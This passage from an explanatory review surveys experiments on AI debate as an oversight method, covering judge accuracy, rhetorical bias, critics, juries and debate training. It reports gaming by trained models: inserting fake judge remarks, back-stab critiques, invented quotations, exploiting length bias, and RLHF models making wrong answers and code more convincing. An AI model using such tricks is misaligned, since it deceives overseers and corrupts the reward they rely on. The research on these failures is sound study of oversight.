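The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve, and it finished less than eight points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who had read a debate were right more often, 75 per cent of the time, when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 28 per cent of the judgements were that confident. Developers could train on these judgements alone, but they would then have no signal on most questions.

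### What rhetoric can change

In both of those experiments, the two debaters were copies of one model with matching instructions. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side also uses rhetoric that appeals to a known weakness in judgement. For four detective stories with known culprits, they had AI models debate whether the culprit or an innocent suspect was guilty. They altered one side's speeches in one of four ways, which they call anchoring, verbosity, fallacy oversight and pro-jargon. They left the other side's speeches unchanged, and both sides had the same facts from the story. The 369 judges whose answers counted had not read the story. Each read one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

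The alterations moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise have split evenly, about 59 per cent would choose a side when its own speeches were altered, and about 41 per cent when its opponent's were. Estimates for each of the four kinds of change ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but every interval included zero. The results don't show which kind matters most, or whether any of them is harmless.

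Liu and colleagues first showed each altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on some model, and unscreened jargon or long-windedness may have less effect. However, the screening used no human verdicts, so it was a much weaker search for persuasive rhetoric than training against human judges would be.

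Speaking order appeared to matter more than rhetoric, but the experiment couldn't separate its effect from differences between the stories. Judges named the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. The main result doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers altered both sides of every story in turn.

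An AI judge showed the opposite preference, giving the second speaker a significant advantage when debaters took turns. In that experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other questions without agreed answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Developers can avoid relying on either order by having both sides write at the same time and then showing the judge the speeches in both orders, as the 2026 study with Claude Opus 4.5 did.

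In the same experiment, Carro and colleagues first recorded which answer each debater gave consistently outside the debate, and treated this as its belief. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended that answer than when they argued against it, which is somewhat encouraging. Yet when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated the ones that went against the debater's own answer as higher in quality. Given a description of the judge, the debaters also tended to choose the side they could expect the judge to like, even when it conflicted with their own answer.

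After giving their verdicts, only 30 per cent of the human judges correctly said which side had used the altered rhetoric, and 11 per cent could name the kind. Those who identified the side had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them from it. But they were asked about it after the verdict, so having just rejected a side may instead have made them quicker to call it biased.

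Liu and colleagues also read the explanations that 242 judges gave for their verdicts. Judges who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest, who wrote about things like motive and opportunity. Nobody has yet tested whether telling judges to focus on physical evidence would improve their verdicts.

### Why both results can be true

Debate helped people in two studies, and rhetoric swayed people during debates in a third. These findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared the same people before and after a debate in which neither side had a special advantage. Liu and colleagues held the debate fixed and gave one side an advantage, but did not test whether judges would have done worse without a debate.

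Suppose judges are right 58 per cent of the time when a debate is evenly matched, and skilful rhetoric shifts their verdicts 9 percentage points towards the side that uses it. They will be right 67 per cent of the time when the honest side uses it and 49 per cent when the dishonest side does. If each side uses it equally often, average accuracy is still 58 per cent, and an experiment that reports only the average will not detect the effect. The numbers come from different tasks, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.

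The 2026 study acknowledges that its debaters argued for fixed statements, so it measured how well judges do on average. But an overseer needs to know how well judges do against the most misleading claims a debater could find, which depends partly on whether rhetoric helps lies more than it helps the truth. Liu and colleagues told their models which style to use, so their results don't show which styles debaters would choose themselves.

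### When judges can check for themselves

Judges in those studies had to rely on what the debaters or consultants told them. Recchia and colleagues let 106 freelancers do their own research. The freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into or out of Lojban, an invented language. For each question they gave a probability, saw GPT-4's answer, gave another probability, searched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final one. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was 75 per cent. With each answer, half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check it.

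Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But their final accuracy was 74 per cent without the list and 73 per cent with it, slightly below the 75 per cent they would have scored by accepting every answer without research.

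Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model, and took this as confirmation. But if 20 minutes of research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise confidence in an answer only from 75 per cent to about 79 per cent. Experts who looked at the answers GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39 per cent of the questions it suggested would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

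These errors were mostly ordinary, since the researchers hadn't selected GPT-4's answers for their effect on anyone. They were also systematic, because participants as a group leaned towards whatever the model had said. If training had selected the answers for that effect, the same habit would make things worse. The official who reads that dry samples are the cautious choice, then spends an afternoon confirming the report's other figures, may become more confident about the clay than she was before she checked them.

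In a smaller experiment, 192 people chatted freely with GPT-3.5 before answering. They were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the model alone. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different from the model's score.

Recchia and colleagues think a similar habit of deference may explain a more hopeful result. In a 2022 experiment led by Samuel Bowman, people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone, apparently because they questioned it closely. But in the records for factual questions, accuracy was highest when people didn't converse with the model at all, and conversations that led to right answers were shorter than those that led to wrong ones (4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6). This pattern would be expected if people answered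 what they already knew and accepted the model's word on the rest. Harder questions would also lead to longer conversations, however, so the records can't confirm that explanation.

Accuracy alone can't show whether an overseer is doing anything useful, because an overseer can score very well just by deferring. An official who approves every report from a system that is right 99 times in 100 will be right 99 per cent of the time, but will never catch a bad report.

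### When an AI judge benefits from a critic

Elasky and colleagues used a score that penalises deference. For right answers and wrong answers separately, they calculated

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the judge's labels of that kind that are correct, and R is the share of answers of that kind that the judge labels correctly. Averaging the two gives a measure called macro-F1. A judge who approves everything when 75 per cent of answers are right has 75 per cent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because it scores zero on the wrong answers.

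The experiments tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Three pairings worked on 976 programming problems and two on 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that transforms one grid into another. The stronger model proposed a solution. A critic, played by the same model, then agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic could not help just by revealing evidence, as debaters could when they quoted from short stories hidden from the judge.

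Compared with open consultancy, the critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0 and 15.7 points in the puzzle pairings. In one programming pairing, the gain was 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions, and in the other two programming pairings the critic made no measurable difference. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. Wrong approvals are the more harmful mistake in training. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not give the same benefit.

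Adding a critic succeeded only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one of the failures, which involved two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic. With a critic, that fell to between 16 and 31 per cent.

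Neither condition held in either of the two unsuccessful pairings, so the five pairings can't show what would happen if only one condition failed. In particular, the experiment doesn't show how a judge that does check would perform with a critic no better than itself. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before using debate to assign rewards.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the whole debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. This probably depends on the task. A critic can refute a program by naming an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input without further argument. In the dam debate, by contrast, the official needed Bob's second reply.

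### Model judges and their prior knowledge

The debates that helped people on scientific subjects had mixed effects on AI judges. When the researchers gave the models no belief to start from, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which chance could explain, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could raise their accuracy only a little, while a capable opponent arguing for the false statement could lower it much more.

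The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the general subject. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4's answers further toward its assigned belief, raising its accuracy from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent when the belief was true and lowering it from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent when the belief was false. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent when its assigned belief was false. But the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may partly measure how each model balances conflicting instructions.

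In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judges received the age, politics and pandemic views of the human participants. These judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the judge's profile, and 77.3 per cent when they didn't. GPT-4o without a profile was right 69.8 per cent of the time, about the same as the human participants. These results contrast with those for Claude Sonnet 4, so it is hard to say whether assigning a character to an AI judge generally helps.

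### Juries, voting and discussion

Since all of these judges make mistakes, developers might prefer to ask several. In theory a jury helps when its members' errors are independent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this with people in several ways, with the following percentages of right answers:

| Arrangement | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
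|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

Weighted voting gave the best final result, but most of its 19-point rise came from the debate. The researchers computed the votes from verdicts that people in the debate and discussion conditions had already given. Those people were individually right 61.3 per cent of the time after the debate. Taking a majority added about one point, and weighting by confidence about four. Three independent judges with 61.3 per cent accuracy would reach the right majority verdict about 67 per cent of the time. The lower accuracy of the actual majorities may mean that the judges shared some errors, though the sample is too small to be sure.

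Discussion produced no clear gain. People who discussed the debate in small groups with a neutral coordinator went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Those who discussed it with two AI models gained about three points, which could be chance.

With AI judges, the make-up of the panel mattered more than its size. When judges discussed a debate, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent for seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent for panels of seven drawn from different models. The mixed panels also had varied demographic profiles, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference under any arrangement. Requiring three copies of one model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

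The uniform panels tended to follow the majority. In panels of three copies, a judge that disagreed with the other two changed its answer during discussion 25 per cent of the time, while judges in the majority did so 8 per cent of the time. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent. An overseer who sees only the panel's final answer can't tell whether a judge changed its answer because it met a compelling argument or because it was outnumbered.

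Lone judges who were right also changed their answer more often than lone judges who were wrong, 26 per cent of the time compared with 18 per cent. The study suggests that incorrect views may have been more persuasive. With three judges, the difference was not statistically reliable once the researchers controlled for confidence, and the models may have been less likely to abandon the false beliefs they had been assigned. The pattern reversed in the mixed panels. With seven judges, those in a wrong minority changed their answer 28 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for those in a right minority.

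Adding AI judges to a human jury would bring in some new information, but less than adding the same number of independent judges would. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people and GPT-4o without a profile reached the same verdict on 67.9 per cent of the debates they both judged. Each was right about 70 per cent of the time, so they would have agreed on about 58 per cent if their errors had been independent. The extra agreement may arise because some claims are hard for everybody or because the same arguments mislead both. The second cause would be worse for a mixed jury, since one well-chosen argument could persuade both kinds of judge.

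## What happens when models are trained to convince a judge

In the experiments described so far, nobody trained the arguer on the judge's verdicts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after training for human approval, to see whether the training made their answers more correct or only more convincing.

The study used two tasks. In one, a small language model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a second small model wrote computer programs. The training used automatic stand-ins for human approval. Two reward models scored the arguments about passages, one based on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on their general preferences between chatbots. A program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests, because people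 in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests. Afterwards, 45 people judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before (%) | Wrong outputs accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
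| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last two columns show f, the share of wrong attempts that a checker accepts, which training raised by 18 to 24 points. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the increase.

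Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Programs written by trained models were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed its evaluator's tests but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the full set but failed an evaluator's test.

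Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. An earlier version had been almost perfect at spotting flaws in code from a model that researchers had trained to insert them. On the models trained for approval, the detector did little better than chance, possibly because these models had no plan to deceive anyone.

### Debaters who learned to persuade

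Two other studies from 2024 found that judges did better when debaters became more persuasive. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reused the short-story task of Michael and colleagues. Judges couldn't read the story, but they could see which quotations were genuine. Each debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to win. This made the debaters more persuasive without changing their parameters.

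As debaters got better at winning, AI judges became more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. AI judges became less accurate as consultants got more persuasive. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after debates, 78 per cent after consultancy and 60 per cent with neither. Only the AI judges' results show how accuracy changed with persuasiveness.

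In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did change the debater's parameters. A small model debated copies of itself on the same kind of question and learned from the verdicts of an AI judge, which the researchers had first tuned on human verdicts. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A consultant trained in a similar way convinced the judge about 50 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent, but the judge became no more accurate.

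The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had at first. The trained consultant mostly repeated itself, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a different AI judge. The two judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants. In the model U = V + E, better support should persuade any competent judge, while an argument that exploits one judge's errors may not work on another. The consultants seem to have learned more about the first judge's errors than the debaters did.

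Debate's advantage over a single consultant came mostly from letting judges hear both cases, and the replies to the opponent added little. Judges were right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant, 72 per cent when the researchers averaged their separate verdicts on a consultant for each side, and 75 per cent when the judges read both consultants together. They were right 77 per cent of the time in debate, where each side could also reply to the other.

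These findings are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators heard only one side. The evaluators had the passage, but three minutes wasn't long enough to check an argument against its several thousand words. In the debates, the judge could rely on the quotations being genuine, and an opponent could supply any that the first debater left out.

Genuine quotations weren't enough by themselves. Khan and colleagues gave their consultants the same software, and more persuasive consultants still made judges less accurate. An opponent may not be enough either. They warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a whole alternative story, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell which version was true.

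### A mathematics student with a weaker examiner

In both debate studies, the researchers told each side which answer to defend and measured how well the judge did. Developers, however, would mainly use debate to train a model to give good answers of its own. Kenton and colleagues tested that use in August 2026, with the weak judge and the eight-vote reward described earlier. The policy, Alice, was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the training did not change. The problems were like those in a difficult American school mathematics contest. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them alone, and Alice started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure results.

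In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution and voted on whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique for the judge to read with the solution. If Alice won a share r of the votes, Bob's reward was 1 − r.

Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

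MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right. If the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, the MCC is about 0.69. Alice then learns a trick that makes the judge accept 69 of her right answers and 27 of her wrong ones, though she is no better at mathematics. Her approval rate rises from 69 to 96 per cent, but the MCC drops to 0.20. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

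In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or Bob. She did this about 90 per cent of the time by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost always by 60 per cent. She also declared some problems flawed and used an authoritative tone. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

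With Bob's critiques, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. On problems kept out of training, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 77.3 per cent with direct rewards for true answers. Adding the critic thus closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and direct rewards. In a mild form of sabotage, the instructions told Alice to give wrong answers. Training with either method taught her to ignore them, and performance again held up better with debate.

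The two-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain than the difference in what happened after the peak. It comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs with varying settings, and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak is higher, but they call this overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. Learning was also slower in the debate runs, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. The slower learning might explain part of the delay in hacking.

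### Stopping at the right time

The baseline's accuracy is 72.6 per cent only if somebody stops the training when accuracy peaks. The researchers could find the peak because they had the true answers. Developers who use an AI judge because they lack true answers would see only a reward that keeps rising, so they wouldn't know when accuracy had started to fall. Under debate, they would lose much less accuracy by stopping too late. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important in practice than the higher peak.

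Developers could occasionally test the model on problems with known answers and stop training when its accuracy dropped. This would work if hacking began at about the same time on the tasks they couldn't check. But a model might still be improving at mathematics after it had learned to write persuasive but worthless safety reports.

They could also watch for warning signs that can be spotted without knowing the true answers, such as the judge's evaluations getting shorter. However, when Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker judge, its responses got shorter under every protocol, including those that limited the hacking. It would be a more direct sign if one phrase or device suddenly spread through Alice's solutions, though someone would have to recognise that it was affecting the verdicts.

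### When the critic wins almost everything

Debate reduced hacking only after the researchers restricted Bob, the opponent they had added to stop Alice from hacking the judge. In early experiments with no limit on the length of critiques, Bob hacked the judge instead by writing longer and longer ones, and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's own account, published with the paper by Kenton and colleagues.

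The remedy was to limit each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduce Bob's reward if he went over. His private reasoning was not limited. The limits shortened the critiques but did less to make them honest. Bob's default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But his reward was higher when Alice lost, and by late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and wrote in capitals that her solution contained a catastrophic flaw. At 150 words he could occasionally dominate again, though Alice's accuracy remained stable.

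Khan and colleagues had already used word limits in their debates for the same reason. The limits have a drawback, because a subtle mistake can take longer to explain than an imaginary one. Bob can explain in one sentence that the clay samples on page 212 were dry. But if the mistake showed up only when someone compared a dozen sets of samples, 100 words might not be enough to explain it, and the official would approve the report even though Bob had found the mistake.

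The team says it keeps only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob may lie as long as his lies lead her to give better answers. His advantage could even help, since it forces her to write solutions that survive a determined attack. But the team adds that his behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence", and that limiting him may keep some real criticisms from reaching the judge.

A further experiment suggests that the judge was part of the difficulty. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict, whether by supporting Alice or opposing her, but Bob improved only slowly. When they rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's answers directly, Bob learned to do it reasonably well. Classifying the answers was therefore easier for Bob to learn than convincing the judge of the truth. This fits the finding of Elasky and colleagues that a critic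 helps only if the judge checks its claims.

Two other ways of helping the judge failed. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than in the baseline. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and the judge eventually did worse than in the baseline. Dividing an argument into small pieces doesn't help much if writing that way interferes with the reasoning and nobody has a reason to point out the bad piece.

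### Weaker judges and rebuttals

To test a judge that depends more on the debaters, the researchers stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Alice hacked this judge sooner. A critique from Bob slowed the decline, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With both, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the stronger judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal made no difference with the stronger judge, whose performance was already stable.

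The arguments themselves got worse. Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and her rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge went back to looking at mathematical details. The two exaggerated arguments may have partly cancelled each other out, but the researchers don't know why this happened. Rebuttals made little difference in the untrained debates of Elasky and colleagues, but they may matter more once a critic has learned to make false accusations, because someone then has to answer those accusations.

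### Better answers from a misled judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with smaller, openly available models. One model both proposed and criticised solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer could reply to the critique, but the critic had the last word.

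With the weaker judge, the proposer's final accuracy under debate was between its accuracy under consultancy and its accuracy when trained on true answers. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, it used what the paper calls a back-stab strategy, first agreeing that the solution looked correct, then attacking it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

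A model can improve even while its judge gets most verdicts wrong, because reinforcement learning depends on whether right answers receive more reward than wrong ones. Suppose again that 70 per cent of the answers are right. A judge who accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones gives the correct verdict 87 per cent of the time. After the critic learns to mislead the judge, the judge might accept only 10 per cent of the right answers and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge would then be correct about 36 per cent of the time, but right answers would still receive five times as much reward on average. If the critic got every answer rejected, all answers would receive the same reward and the proposer would have nothing to learn from. This may be why accuracy held up in one experiment and collapsed in the early runs of the other.

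Wells and colleagues trained each version only once, on one set of problems, and put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for consultancy. Accuracy also rose under consultancy, so their experiment doesn't test whether debate can prevent the decline that Kenton and colleagues saw in their baseline. Kenton and colleagues add that the smaller model was already close to its best on those problems when training began. But both teams saw critics learn to mislead the judge. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which gave the critic the last word and no incentive to be honest. They suggest having both sides make final statements at the same time, or penalising a critic when the proposer shows its criticism was spurious. They don't yet know whether these changes would keep working or whether the critic would learn another way to mislead the judge.

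### Does the critic need training?

Training both sides is expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, tried to predict its effects without changing any parameters. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, about 52,500 texts in all. A weaker model scored every line of debate, and the researchers calculated which solution best-of-n selection would choose. If an answer has rank k among N candidates, with N the best, the chance that it wins when n are drawn at random with replacement is

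(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The top answer out of 50 is selected 2 per cent of the time when n is 1 and about 18 per cent when n is 10. The researchers could increase n separately for the proposer and the critic, which showed how much selection on each side contributed.

Without a critic, stronger selection made programming solutions more convincing but less accurate, though it raised accuracy on visual puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced such hacking on programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programs and puzzles but hurt on proofs. Choosing the critic's most effective critiques instead of typical ones made no measurable difference on average, but the main experiment covered only 28 questions and could have missed a small effect.

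Better critiques did help on some programming problems, when they included an input on which the program failed. In one published example, though, the judge reached the right verdict for a bad reason. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps it takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. According to the critique, the formula gives 6 for three points in a row, starting from the middle, when the answer should be 4. The judge was completely convinced, and the program was indeed wrong, but the correct answer is 5, not 4. The first step always reaches one end, and reaching the other takes another 4 steps on average.

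Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that critics that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than the baseline, and concluded that training both was essential. The results may differ because best-of-n selection starts afresh with each question, whereas a model in training can learn a trick that works on every question. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes whatever the problem is. Alice could also learn the weaknesses of a critic that never changes. Gould and colleagues also suspect that a trained critic might become useful under stronger selection, once the proposer starts to exploit an untrained one.

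### From a model judge to a person

Experiments with mathematics can show whether accuracy falls while the judge's approval rises, because the true answers are known. They also let researchers compare protocols over many rounds of training with the same judge. But mathematics is a favourable subject for debate because a judge can often recalculate a disputed step. The judge has no equivalent check when debaters disagree about whether a policy is fair or a research plan is promising.

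Some of the tricks would probably fail with people. An official who read "the judge is convinced" in a report would not mistake the sentence for her own verdict, so this kind of hacking is closer to an adversarial example than to a compelling argument. She might also stop taking Bob seriously after he had claimed to find a catastrophic flaw fifty times, while a frozen judge model would respond as it did the first time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debates which helped people could make AI judges less accurate, so a model's verdicts are an unreliable guide to a person's.

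Training might still find arguments that fool people who resist crude tricks. The evaluators of 2024 accepted invented evidence and tangled programs from small models that had trained only on rough imitations of human approval. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that even a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns from debates. None of the debate experiments here trained debaters directly on people's verdicts, so they don't show how quickly debaters would learn to exploit a human judge, or whether an opponent would prevent it.

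The researchers who ran the Gemini experiments expect AI models to judge most training debates, while people write the rules and audit the results. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of words or word fragments, too many for a person to read every time. If they are right, a frozen model judge is a realistic choice for the experiment, but human errors still matter when people decide whether the training has worked. An auditor who spends a few minutes on each of the trained model's answers would be in much the same position as the evaluators who accepted up to 70 per cent of the wrong ones.
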